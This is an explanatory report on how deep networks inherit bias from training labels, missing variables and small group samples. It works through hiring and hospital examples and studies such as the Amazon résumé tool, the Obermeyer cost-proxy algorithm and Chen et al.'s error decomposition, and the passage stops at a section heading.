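# How deep networks inherit bias from training data and from variables they cannot observe

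## What a network learns from its data, and what counts as bias

Machine learning fits a program to recorded examples, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote by hand. A deep neural network, which most current systems for images, speech and text use, is a long chain of simple calculations containing numbers called weights. Fitting the network means adjusting the weights until its outputs match the examples well. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) lists loans, insurance, job interviews, college admissions and criminal risk assessment among the decisions that machine learning now informs. The examples in these fields mostly record how institutions treated people and what happened to those people afterwards, so a model fitted to them can repeat old faults. This problem is usually called bias, but it has several causes and the word is used in several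 senses.

### A model that screens job applicants

Suppose a company wants a model to pick which applicants for its customer-support desk its recruiters should interview. It has ten years of files on past applicants. The inputs, X, are the résumé, typed answers to a few questions and test score in each file. Each file also records the label, Y, which is 1 if a recruiter invited the applicant to an interview and 0 if not. The company trains the model to predict Y from X.

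The true target, Y*, is whether the applicant would do the job well. The company wants to know this, but no file contains it. The group attribute, A, is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, by which someone might later compare how the model treats people. It may or may not be among the inputs. The unobserved variable, U, is anything missing from X that affected the outcome or the recruiter's decision. In this company, U includes what recruiters heard when they telephoned a former employer before deciding, because they never wrote it down.

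The model uses X to compute a score, f(X), between 0 and 1. A separate rule turns the score into a decision. In the simplest rule, which Baumann also describes, everyone whose score is above a fixed threshold gets a yes.

### What training aims at

Training starts from arbitrary weights. The training program runs a batch of old applications through the network, compares each score with the label, and computes a penalty, called the loss, for the gap between them. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. The program repeats these steps many thousands of times.

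Suppose 100 applicants have identical inputs, so the network must give them all the same score. Recruiters invited 30 of them. If the loss is the squared gap between score and label, the average loss is 0.30 for a score of 0, 0.25 for a score of 0.5, and 0.21 for a score of 0.3, which is the minimum. Classifiers more often use the logarithmic loss, which here averages −0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q) for a score q and is also lowest at q = 0.3. With either loss, the best score is the share of these applicants whom recruiters invited.

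The general form of this share is the conditional expectation, E[Y|X]: the average label among all cases with the same inputs. For any model f, the expected squared loss splits into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − E[Y|X])²] + E[(f(X) − E[Y|X])²]

The cross term vanishes because the labels' deviations from their own average at each value of X average to zero. The first part is noise, the error that remains for the best possible predictor given these inputs, and it does not depend on the model. Training can reduce only the second part, which reaches zero when f(X) equals E[Y|X]. So with enough data, enough weights to represent the function, and a training procedure that finds the minimum, the network's output approaches E[Y|X].

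Suppose the 100 résumés now differ in one line of text that reveals the applicant's sex. Recruiters invited 20 of the 50 men and 10 of the 50 women. A network that predicts 0.3 for everybody still has an average loss of 0.21, while one that predicts 0.4 for the men and 0.2 for the women has a loss of 0.20. Training therefore pushes the network towards different predictions for men and women, whether the recruiters were prejudiced or had good reasons. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, build their analysis on the point that a "perfect" model, with no error on its training data, would still reflect the bias in that data.

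Real networks only approximate E[Y|X]. An applicant's score will usually be close to the local average if the files contain many similar applicants, but if they contain few, it depends heavily on the network's design and the details of training. Large networks can also fit their training labels almost without error, as Jones and Glocker note, so they can reproduce the chance details of individual cases as well as the averages. Developers have to measure how closely a given network approximates E[Y|X] on new applicants.

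### Two senses of bias

In statistics, bias is systematic error, the kind that does not average out over many cases. In public debate, bias is an unwanted difference in how a system treats groups of people. (Engineers also use the word for a constant that each unit of a network adds to its sum, which has nothing to do with either.)

A model can make a systematic error without changing the decisions based on its scores. If the screening model scores every applicant 0.1 too high, a company that invites the 300 highest scorers will still invite the same people.

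People argue more about the reverse case, in which a model's predictions are statistically unbiased but differ between groups. Say the support desk closes at midnight, fewer women than men stay in the job for that reason, and a model predicts this correctly. It recommends fewer women, but its scores are right on average for each sex, so there is no statistical error to correct. Whether the difference is unwanted depends on whether the company could have changed the shifts, and on what one thinks an employer owes its applicants.

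Systematic error also depends on what the network is meant to predict. A network that has reached E[Y|X] predicts what recruiters did without systematic error, but it may have a large systematic error when used to predict who would do the job well.

More data of the same kind will not show which differences are unwanted because, as Jones and Glocker point out, opposing causal accounts can fit the same dataset. In the example, prejudice could explain why recruiters invited fewer women than men with the same résumé. So could the telephone calls, if former employers happened to describe the women less favourably (which might reflect the employers' own prejudice). The recorded X, A and Y would be the same in either case, so anyone who calls the gap a bias, or denies that it is one, is relying on an assumption about U.

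### Where bias can enter

Compare the model's score with the best forecast that anyone could make from everything relevant, including the telephone call. The difference between the two has three parts:

f(X) − E[Y*|X,U] = (f(X) − E[Y|X]) + (E[Y|X] − E[Y*|X]) + (E[Y*|X] − E[Y*|X,U])

The first bracket is the failure to learn the data, and both the sample and the training contribute to it. If the company received few applications from older people, the network has little data from which to learn their pattern. If an application's chance of entering the training set depends only on the inputs, this shortage leaves E[Y|X] unchanged but makes f a worse estimate of it. If that chance also depends on the label, for example because the company threw away most of its rejected applications, the sampling changes E[Y|X] itself. Training adds further error because it may settle on a pattern that is easy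 to fit and ignore a better one that is harder to fit.

The second bracket is the gap between the label and the true target, in this case between being invited and being good at the job. A gap that is the same for everybody may do little harm to any one group, but a gap that differs between groups is label bias. A network reproduces this bias more exactly as it gets better at predicting the labels.

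The third bracket comes from the inputs. Two applicants with identical files get the same score, even if only one former employer was full of praise. The resulting errors cancel out across all applicants with the same file, but they may not cancel out within one group, because the content of the calls may differ between groups. Leaving out U can also distort how the model uses the inputs it does have, which statisticians call omitted variable bias.

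Bias can also enter in two ways that the equation doesn't cover. The first is through selective labels. The company might try to repair its label by replacing invitations with performance reviews after one year, but only people it hired have reviews, so the new training data contain no outcomes for anyone the recruiters turned away. The second is through how the model is used after training. A manager sets the threshold, recruiters follow some recommendations and overrule others, and a branch in another city adopts the model for a different pool of applicants. The resulting invitations become next year's training data.

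### Measures of group difference

The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. They also show who would do the job well, which no real company knows. The model scores every applicant either 0.8 or 0.2, and the company invites those with 0.8.

| Group | Score | Applicants | Would do the job well | Would not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 (invited) | 500 | 400 | 100 |
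| 1 | 0.2 (rejected) | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| 2 | 0.8 (invited) | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| 2 | 0.2 (rejected) | 700 | 140 | 560 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable decision. It is 50% in group 1 (500 of 1,000) and 30% in group 2. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so for group 2 it is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6.

The false negative rate is the share of suitable people whom the model rejects. In group 1 that is 100 of 500, or 20%. In group 2 it is 140 of 380, about 37%, so a suitable candidate from group 2 is nearly twice as likely to be denied an interview. The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable people whom the model accepts, which is 100 of 500 (20%) in group 1 and 60 of 620 (just under 10%) in group 2. A false positive benefits the applicant in hiring, but in fraud detection it is the harmful error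 because it accuses an innocent person, so the two rates have to be interpreted differently for each use.

Calibration means that among cases with a score of p, a share p have the outcome. The model in the table is perfectly calibrated in both groups, since 80% of applicants with the high score are suitable (400 of 500 in group 1 and 240 of 300 in group 2), as are 20% of those with the low score (100 of 500 and 140 of 700). A given score therefore means the same thing in both groups, but the model still rejects a much larger share of the suitable applicants in group 2. When groups differ in their share of suitable people, an imperfect model cannot in general satisfy all of these measures at once.

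A network that has reached E[Y|X] is calibrated to its label, because its score is the average label among similar cases. If the inputs reveal the group, it is also calibrated within each group. But an auditor normally has Y and lacks Y*, so the last two columns would hold the recruiters' old decisions. If the recruiters wrongly rejected a good candidate and the model did too, the audit would count this as a correct rejection. Selection rates and impact ratios avoid this problem because they use no label, but that also means they contain no information about who was suitable.

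The best-known threshold for the impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, which dates from 1978. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024), federal enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The 0.6 in the table would be well below this threshold. However, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers or if special recruiting made the applicant pool atypical.

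The guidelines' future is uncertain. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June 2026 that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. A month later, National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the commission planned to rescind them, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Rescission would not change Title VII itself, including its provisions against practices that disadvantage a group, which require no proof of intent. The impact ratio also appears in local law. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) requires it, by sex and by race or ethnicity, in the yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools.

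### What deep networks add

Almost all of this applies to simpler models as well as neural networks. A regression on three columns, or even a table of past invitation rates by test score, would be affected by the same faulty label, missing telephone calls and unrecorded outcomes if it were built from the same files.

For the regression, someone at the company decided to include the test score and leave out the postcode, and anyone can print the weight that each column received. A deep network can instead take the whole résumé as text, or a recorded interview as pixels and sound. Its layers compute intermediate quantities, called features, and training adjusts them to lower the loss. Turns of phrase, gaps between dates, an accent or the lighting in the applicant's room can all end up in a feature if they correlated with invitations in the old files. Nobody chose these patterns as inputs, and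 they can't be removed by deleting a column. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task.

Jones and Glocker give this a formal shape for medical images. They split the image into a part that the disease causes, X_Z, and a part that carries information about the patient's group, X_A, and they call the data unbiased if X_A adds nothing to the prediction of the label once X_Z is known:

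p(y | x_Z) = p(y | x_Z, x_A)

An analyst can at least attempt that split by hand when the data has named columns. In an image, the split is only theoretical, because the same pixels can carry both kinds of information.

A small model may be unable to represent a separate pattern for each group, so it has to fit one compromise pattern to all of them. A large network trained on plenty of data can represent the separate patterns and come much closer to E[Y|X]. This closer fit shrinks the first bracket in the three-part equation above but leaves the other two unchanged.

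## Labels that carry past decisions or measure the wrong thing

Label bias is a gap between the label and the true target that differs between groups. It comes from how the labels were produced, so neither a larger network nor longer training reduces it.

### How unequal recording becomes unequal prediction

Suppose a hospital wants to find the patients who need extra care. In each of two groups, 30% of patients truly need it (Y* = 1). The hospital's files show a need (Y = 1) only if a doctor wrote one down. Doctors did so for 90% of the needy patients in group 1 but only 60% in group 2, perhaps because people in group 2 see a doctor less often. Assume that no healthy patient has a recorded need. The share of patients with a recorded need is then:

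Group 1: 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27

Group 2: 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18

If the inputs reveal a patient's group and nothing else useful, a network trained on these files learns to predict 27% for group 1 and 18% for group 2. Group 2 then appears to need a third less care, although both groups need the same amount. If the inputs did not reveal the group either, and the groups were the same size, the network would predict 22.5% for everyone, which is too low for both groups but creates no gap between them.

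With richer inputs, each patient's score is their true probability of need multiplied by their group's recording rate, provided that the rate is the same for everyone in the group. The scores still rank patients correctly within each group, but comparisons between groups are wrong. If the hospital offers care to everyone who scores at least 0.45, patients in group 1 qualify at a true probability of 0.50 and patients in group 2 at 0.75.

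More data does not correct this error. With 1,000 patients from group 2, the share with a recorded need will usually fall between 15.6% and 20.4%. With 100,000, it will usually fall between 17.8% and 18.2%. The true figure of 30% is outside both ranges, and the larger sample mainly makes the hospital more confident in the wrong number.

Developers normally check a model on cases that they held back from training, but those cases come from the same files. For group 2, a model that predicts 0.18 for everybody has an average squared loss of 0.148 against the recorded labels, while a model that predicts the true rate of 0.30 has a loss of 0.162. Against true need, the first model has the higher loss, 0.224 compared with 0.210. The hospital has only the recorded labels, so it would choose the first model, which is wrong.

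A fairness audit can mislead in the same way. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, 300 of them needy, and a perfect model flags exactly those 300. In group 1, the files list 270 of them as needy, so the audit counts 30 false alarms among the 730 people listed as healthy, or 4%. In group 2, the files list only 180 as needy, so the audit counts 120 false alarms among 820 people, or 15%. An auditor would conclude that the model flags group 2 too readily and might ask the developers to make it flag fewer patients in that group.

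### When the label is a past decision

In hiring, lending and admissions, the easiest label to get is a past human decision. If recruiters invited 90% of the suitable men and 60% of the suitable women, and nobody else, a model trained on their invitations would underrate the women just as the hospital's model underrates group 2. Economists have proved a theorem in which a model trained to predict a biased decision inherits the bias. Training on a company's current employees raises a related problem, because past hiring decisions determined who is in the data.

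The best-known case is a résumé-rating tool that Amazon started to build in 2014. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters described it in October 2018, citing people familiar with the project. The tool gave applicants one to five stars. Its developers trained it on résumés that the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool was not rating applicants for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. Engineers edited the models to make them neutral to these terms, but could not guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its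 recommendations.

A shortage of women in the training data is not enough to make a model prefer men, though people often cite the Amazon case as proof that it is. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply and recruiters invite 30% of each. If an invitation is labelled 1 and a rejection 0, the average label is 0.3 for both groups, so the best prediction contains no penalty for women. A model would learn a penalty if résumés with the word "women's" had a good label less often than other résumés. Past prejudice could cause that, but so could chance in a small sample, or a training set that took its good and bad examples from different pools. Reuters did not report which label Amazon used, so it is unknown how much of the problem came from recruiters' decisions. It also did not say whether the models were deep networks. It described about 500 models for different jobs and locations, each of which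 learned to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés.

### When the label is a stand-in

The other common source of label bias is using a label that is easy to measure but only roughly matches the target. The clearest evidence comes from US health care, where hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra attention to patients with complex needs. Because places are expensive, a commercial algorithm scores patients to help decide who gets one. Tools of this type cover roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues in October 2019, examined one of the most widely used. The team had the algorithm's inputs, scores and training label, as well as data on the patients' later health, whereas outsiders can usually see only what such a product recommends.

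The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. It did not use race. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically became candidates for the programme, and the hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

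Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients. They also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated removing this gap by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

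The algorithm looked fair, however, when judged by its own label, cost. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, actual costs in the next year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so the scores were about equally accurate for both. The bias came from using cost to measure need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so an accurate forecast of cost understated their illness. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more emergency care and dialysis. Because all the patients had insurance, Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles, such as transport, time off work, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

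To test how much the label matters, the team used the hospital's data to train three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The first predicted total costs, the second avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
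| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models perform similarly by the usual measures, and a developer could have defended any of the labels. Yet the Black share of the top group almost doubles from the first row to the last.

Doctors corrected little of this. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

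The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and cost, keeping the inputs and the training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a drop of 84%.

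That figure probably overstates the repair's success somewhat, because the new label includes health and the test also measures health. A count of chronic conditions is only a stand-in for health. It depends on diagnoses, and a patient who rarely sees a doctor receives fewer, so the count may still understate Black patients' needs. The laboratory results are better evidence, since a high blood sugar reading does not depend on a doctor's opinion, though somebody has to order the test. The programme needs to identify the patients who will benefit most from extra care. Hospitals assume these are the sickest patients, but none of the three labels tests that assumption.

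Obermeyer and colleagues do not describe the commercial algorithm as a deep network, and the mechanism does not require one. A simple regression on the same claims would also predict lower costs for Black patients than for equally sick White patients, to the extent that its inputs captured the difference.

### A label taken from patients' own reports

The choice of label can also reveal something that the standard measure misses, as in a study of knee pain by Pierson and colleagues (2021) that used a deep network. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, use this study as their main example of an algorithm built to reduce health disparities.

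Black patients in the United States report more pain from osteoarthritis of the knee than White patients. Radiologists judge the severity of the disease from X-rays, usually with the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a scale from 0 to 4 that researchers developed decades ago in White British populations. Most of the gap in pain remains when Black and White patients have the same grade. The additional pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grade may not reflect some of the damage inside it.

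The team used data on 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. They trained a convolutional network, a type of deep network designed for images, on 25,049 observations from 2,877 of these people. The input was a knee X-ray, and the main label was the patient's own pain score for that knee, from 0 to 100, with lower scores for worse pain. The team also trained the network to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features of the X-ray, to steer it towards medically meaningful patterns. They tested it on the remaining 1,295 people.

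Before any adjustment, Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse than those of other patients. The gap was 9.7 points among knees with the same radiologists' grade and 6.1 points among knees with the same network prediction, so the grade accounted for 9% of the gap and the network for 43%. The network also explained more than the grade did of the differences by income (32% against 16%) and education (30% against 8%). If the team had trained the network only on the radiologists' grade, even a perfect network would have explained just 9% of the racial gap, because it would have reproduced the grade.

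These results show that X-rays contain information about pain that the grade leaves out and that is relevant to the racial gap. They are weaker evidence about the cause of the pain. An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI presented the study as answering "definitively" whether the pain came from outside the knee. Grote and Keeling note more cautiously that the researchers attribute the gap to factors inside the knee without giving a causal explanation. The team could not identify which features the network used. A visible change in the bone might cause pain, or it might be a sign of something else that does, such as years of heavy work. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023), who later trained deep networks on more than 50,000 X-rays from the same project, start from the view that factors both inside and outside the knee affect how patients perceive pain.

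If a patient's race can be detected from an X-ray, a network trained on pain scores can learn that Black patients report more pain and use this in its prediction. Adjusting for the prediction would then remove part of the racial gap in pain without explaining it. The team found that the network predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group. This rules out a network that detects only race, but the network could still be combining signs of race with signs of damage.

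The team also retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn that signs of being Black go with more pain. It still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, or roughly a fifth of it. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples explained, on average, 4.9 times as much as the grade did. A fifth therefore seems a fairly safe estimate, for this dataset, of how much of the gap the grade and the network can together trace to the knee. The team interprets the rest of the 43% as coming from kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients, but part of it could come from the network recognizing race.

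If surgeons defined severe disease by the network's prediction instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement would rise from 11% to 22%. The researchers call this analysis speculative because they did not observe how surgeons decide and could not test whether the additional operations would help. The network also predicts individual pain poorly, accounting for 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade.

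### What a designer must assume to correct a label

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) use a causal diagram to describe the general problem. The inputs X influence both the model's recommendation and the human's decision. Information that only the human has, part of U in this report's notation, influences only the human's decision. That decision can change both the true target and the label, sometimes in different ways. For instance, enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can raise the cost of care while improving the patient's health.

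From this diagram they derive five ways in which a label can go wrong:

- Measurement error: the label misstates the target, as cost misstates need.
- Intervention effects: the earlier decision changed the outcome. Patients whom a programme helped can look as if they had never been at risk.
- Selective labels: the decision determined whether anyone recorded the outcome at all.
- Selection bias: the decision depended on people's characteristics, so some groups are over- or under-represented among the recorded outcomes.
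- Confounding: something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome.

Measurement error can affect any task, but the other four arise only where the decision affects the outcome. For example, a moderator may wrongly label a comment as toxic, but the label does not change what the comment says.

Guerdan and colleagues then divide the building of a model into two steps. In the measurement step, the designers estimate the true target, Y*, from the recorded data, such as the inputs, past decisions and one or more labels. In the prediction step, they train a model to predict this estimate from the inputs. They can test the prediction step on held-out cases, but they cannot test the measurement step this way or learn it from the data, because the data do not include Y*. Designers who train directly on the recorded label, Y, have also taken a measurement step, because they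 assume that Y equals Y*. This assumption is common in research too. Of 72 experiments on how people make decisions with the help of models, 66 treated the label as the target, gave people and models the same information, and ignored any effect of decisions on outcomes.

The hospital example makes the difficulty concrete. Let s be the share of needy patients whose need is on file and r the share of healthy patients whom the files wrongly list as needy. If p* is the true rate of need, the recorded rate is

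p = s p* + r (1 − p*)

and solving for p* gives

p* = (p − r) / (s − r)

For group 2, with p = 0.18, s = 0.6 and r = 0, this returns the correct 30%. A designer who believed doctors recorded 90% of needs in both groups would get 20% and conclude that group 2 really is healthier. One who believed they recorded only 50% would get 36%. The files are the same in all three cases, so the designers have to get s and r from another source.

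A second record of the same need can help if its errors are independent of the first record's errors. Suppose a home-visit service, which also lists no healthy patients, finds half of the needy patients in group 2, whether or not a doctor has recorded them. The doctors' files then list 18% of the group, the service lists 15%, and both list 9%. The doctors recorded 9/15, or 60%, of the patients the service found, so their recording rate must be 60% and the true rate of need is 18%/0.6 = 30%. Latent class analysis, one of the methods that Guerdan and colleagues review, extends this idea to several imperfect labels. It fails if the errors are related. If people who avoid doctors also refuse home visits, the overlap might be 12% instead of 9%, and the same calculation would give a true rate of only 22.5%.

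Other corrections rest on other assumptions. Some methods treat the decision as correct in cases where experts consistently agree, which fails if the experts share a prejudice. Others use differences in leniency between decision-makers, or assume that the data include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. When no assumption seems safe, designers can at least compare a model with several outcomes it was not trained on, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, or calculate how large the label's error would have to be to overturn their conclusion. Guerdan and colleagues also recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment in which designers imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and list the worries that remain. For example, a perfect forecast of cost would leave the health programme's whole problem in place.

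### A recent test with neural networks

Designers who know the error rates can build them into a network's training. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) does this with ProbLog, a programming language for rules that hold with a given probability. The network predicts the true target, a short program converts this into a prediction of the recorded label, and the loss compares that prediction with the actual recorded label. In the hospital example, the program would multiply the network's output for group 2, f(X), by 0.6. The loss is then lowest when 0.6 × f(X) = 0.18, so training pushes f(X) towards 0.30. After training, the designers drop the conversion and use the network's own output.

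On synthetic data with known error rates, a network trained with this method came close to one trained on the correct labels, in both accuracy and the difference between groups. Small mistakes in the assumed error rates did little harm, but larger mistakes did more.

A harder test used records of 856 students. The correct label was whether a student had passed an exam. The biased label came from people who guessed the result from the student's file after the experimenters had primed them to underrate boys. Networks trained with the correction predicted the real results better than those trained with several standard fairness methods, but not as well as a network trained on the real results. When Adriaensen and colleagues scored the models against the biased guesses instead, the standard methods appeared better, as we would expect from the arithmetic in the hospital example.

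They also tested a much larger network on detecting whether celebrities' mouths were slightly open in photographs. The original labels contained many errors, which were related to smiling, image blur and high cheekbones. Training on cleaned labels improved the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by about 10%. The correction recovered part of this gain, and it recovered more when it allowed for all three characteristics together than for any one alone.

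In all these tests, the researchers knew the error rates or could estimate them from cases that had both a biased and a correct label. They did not try to learn the rates and the network together, because many combinations fit the biased labels equally well, including some with a biased network. A hospital would therefore have to examine a sample of people from each group, chosen regardless of whether they had ever seen a doctor, and measure how many of those who needed care were missing from its files.

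## Why errors are higher for some groups: few examples and less informative inputs

Suppose the hospital has now examined enough people to correct every label. Its model can still make more mistakes for one group than for another. It may have learned from too few patients in that group, or their files may contain less useful information. Collecting more files of the same kind helps only with the first problem.

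### Splitting a gap in error into its parts

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to tell these causes apart. They imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size. They then split the model's expected error for a group, a, into three parts:

γₐ = Nₐ + Bₐ + Vₐ

N is noise, the error of the best possible predictor given the inputs. B is model bias, how far the model's average prediction over all the samples is from the best possible prediction. V is variance, how far the prediction of a model trained on any single sample is from that average.

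In a hypothetical group of applicants with identical inputs, 40% would do the job well. Half of the training samples produce a model that scores them 0.2, and the other half produce one that scores them 0.4. Even the correct score of 0.4 has an expected squared error of 0.24, which is the noise. The average score is 0.3, so the model bias is (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.01. Each model's score is 0.1 away from the average, so the variance is also 0.01. The total error is the sum of the three, 0.26.

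The gap between two groups is then

Γ = |(N₁ − N₂) + (B₁ − B₂) + (V₁ − V₂)|

The same split works for error rates, including false positive and false negative rates, if the noise and the variance each get a correction factor. For example, where a model's usual answer is wrong, variation between samples sometimes produces the right one, so variance lowers the error there.

Model bias and variance are both part of the failure to learn the data, the first bracket in the three-part equation near the start of this report. Chen and colleagues describe noise as the effect of unobserved variables, U. Measuring new variables is the only way to reduce it. Their analysis takes the labels as given, so it cannot detect label bias.

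They also prove a limit on what a developer can achieve with a fixed set of inputs. If the noise differs between two groups, no model can have the same expected error in both unless it gets additional information or has more model bias or variance than the best possible predictor. The proof takes two lines. If Γ = 0, then

N₂ − N₁ = (B₁ − B₂) + (V₁ − V₂)

The left side is nonzero, so at least one term on the right is also nonzero. The best possible predictor, however, has no model bias and no variance.

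A developer who equalises the errors anyway has to make some predictions worse than they need to be. Some fairness methods do this deliberately, for example by randomising some decisions for the group with the lower error. Chen and colleagues consider this unjustifiable in tasks such as judging how ill a patient is. They think sacrificing accuracy for equal errors makes sense only if the model is already close to the best possible one and no additional variables can be measured.

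### When a group has few examples

Training lowers the average loss over all cases, so each group counts in proportion to its size. Suppose 950 applicants from group 1 and 50 from group 2 have the same test score, and 80% of those in group 1 would do the job well but only 40% of those in group 2 would. A model too simple to treat the groups separately must make the same prediction for everyone, and the prediction with the lowest average squared loss is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.78. That is off by 0.02 for group 1 and by 0.38 for group 2. A prediction of 0.6 would be off by 0.2 for both groups, but its average loss would be higher.

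This error is model bias, so having ten times as many applicants in the same proportions would leave the best single score at 0.78. Giving each case from the rare group more weight would move the score towards 0.4, but would increase the error for group 1.

A larger network avoids this compromise if the inputs reveal the group, but it must then estimate group 2's score from only 50 people. The variance of a share p estimated from n cases is p(1 − p)/n, which is 0.00017 for group 1 and 0.0048 for group 2, nearly thirty times as much. The estimate will typically be off by about one percentage point for group 1 and seven for group 2. More data does help here, since ten times as many applicants would cut both variances to a tenth.

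When Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each group in preliminary tests, errors rose for both groups because each model had fewer examples and could not learn from the other group's.

Developers can estimate how much more data would help by training on samples of increasing size and plotting each group's error. Such learning curves usually come close to a power law, for deep networks as well as simpler models:

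γₐ(nₐ) = αₐ nₐ^(−βₐ) + δₐ

The first term shrinks as nₐ, the number of examples from the group, grows. The second term, δₐ, is the error that remains even with unlimited data, and consists of noise and any lasting model bias.

Say α = 2, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.05 for both groups. With 10,000 examples, group 1 has an error of 2/100 + 0.05 = 0.07. With 400, group 2 has an error of 2/20 + 0.05 = 0.15. Collecting 1,200 more examples from group 2 lowers its error to 0.10, while collecting 1,200 more from group 1 lowers its error by only about 0.001. If group 2's floor δ were 0.09 instead, a gap of 0.04 would remain even when both groups had 10,000 examples.

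In practice, the error floors are hard to estimate. Chen and colleagues show this with artificial data whose true noise they knew. Curves fitted to smaller samples gave unreliable floors because most of the error still came from the term that shrinks with more data. The curves of two groups can also cross, so the gap between them may close and reopen as the data grow.

Chen and colleagues' clearest case of too few examples comes from 13,244 book reviews on the website Goodreads, only 18% of which were of books by women. A model that predicted the star rating from the text had a mean squared error of 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. The fitted floors were almost equal, at 0.0011 and 0.0013, which suggests that noise did not cause the gap, but this is weak evidence because floors this low are implausible for something as personal as a star rating. In a more convincing second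 experiment, the researchers held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that number to the full 1,939. The error for women's books fell well below the error for men's. Giving the model more words lowered the errors but did not narrow the gap.

### When the inputs say less about one group

Inputs can be noisier for one group than for another even if the labels are correct and the data unlimited. Suppose true ability has the same distribution in two groups of applicants, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A company sees only each applicant's test score, which is ability plus random error. The test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability. It is 0.8 in group 1 but 0.4 in group 2, perhaps because many people in group 2 take the test in their second language and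 some questions depend on knowing an unfamiliar word.

If ability and error follow normal distributions, the best estimate of someone's ability is

estimate = 50 + reliability × (score − 50)

A score of 70 therefore becomes an estimate of 50 + 0.8 × 20 = 66 in group 1 and 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 58 in group 2. The estimates are right on average in both groups, because luck accounts for more of a high score in group 2.

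The company invites everyone with an estimated ability of at least 60, which requires a score of 62.5 in group 1 and 75 in group 2. About 13% of group 1 and 6% of group 2 get an invitation, although 16% of each group has a true ability above 60. The difference is larger for strong applicants. Someone with a true ability of 70 has a 93% chance of an invitation in group 1 and a 34% chance in group 2.

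An unreliable test can favour the group it measures badly. If the company had many vacancies and set the cut-off at 40, it would invite 87% of group 1 and 94% of group 2, because the estimates for group 2 stay closer to the average. The result also depends on whether the inputs reveal the group. If they don't, the gap at a cut-off of 60 reverses. With groups of equal size, the best estimate then reaches 60 at a score of about 67, and roughly 6% of group 1 and 14% of group 2 score higher than that, because random error spreads group 2's scores more widely.

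The noise in this example, measured as squared error, is 20 in group 1 and 60 in group 2. Data on a million more applicants with one score each would change neither figure. The result that Chen and colleagues prove implies that the company could equalise the errors with these inputs only by predicting worse than it could for at least one group, for instance by adding 40 to the error for group 1. The company could instead collect more scores per applicant. The test's random error has a variance of 25 in group 1 and 150 in group 2, so averaging six tests with independent errors would reduce the error variance in group 2 to 150/6 = 25, the same as for one test in group 1.

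### Two experiments in which both causes appear

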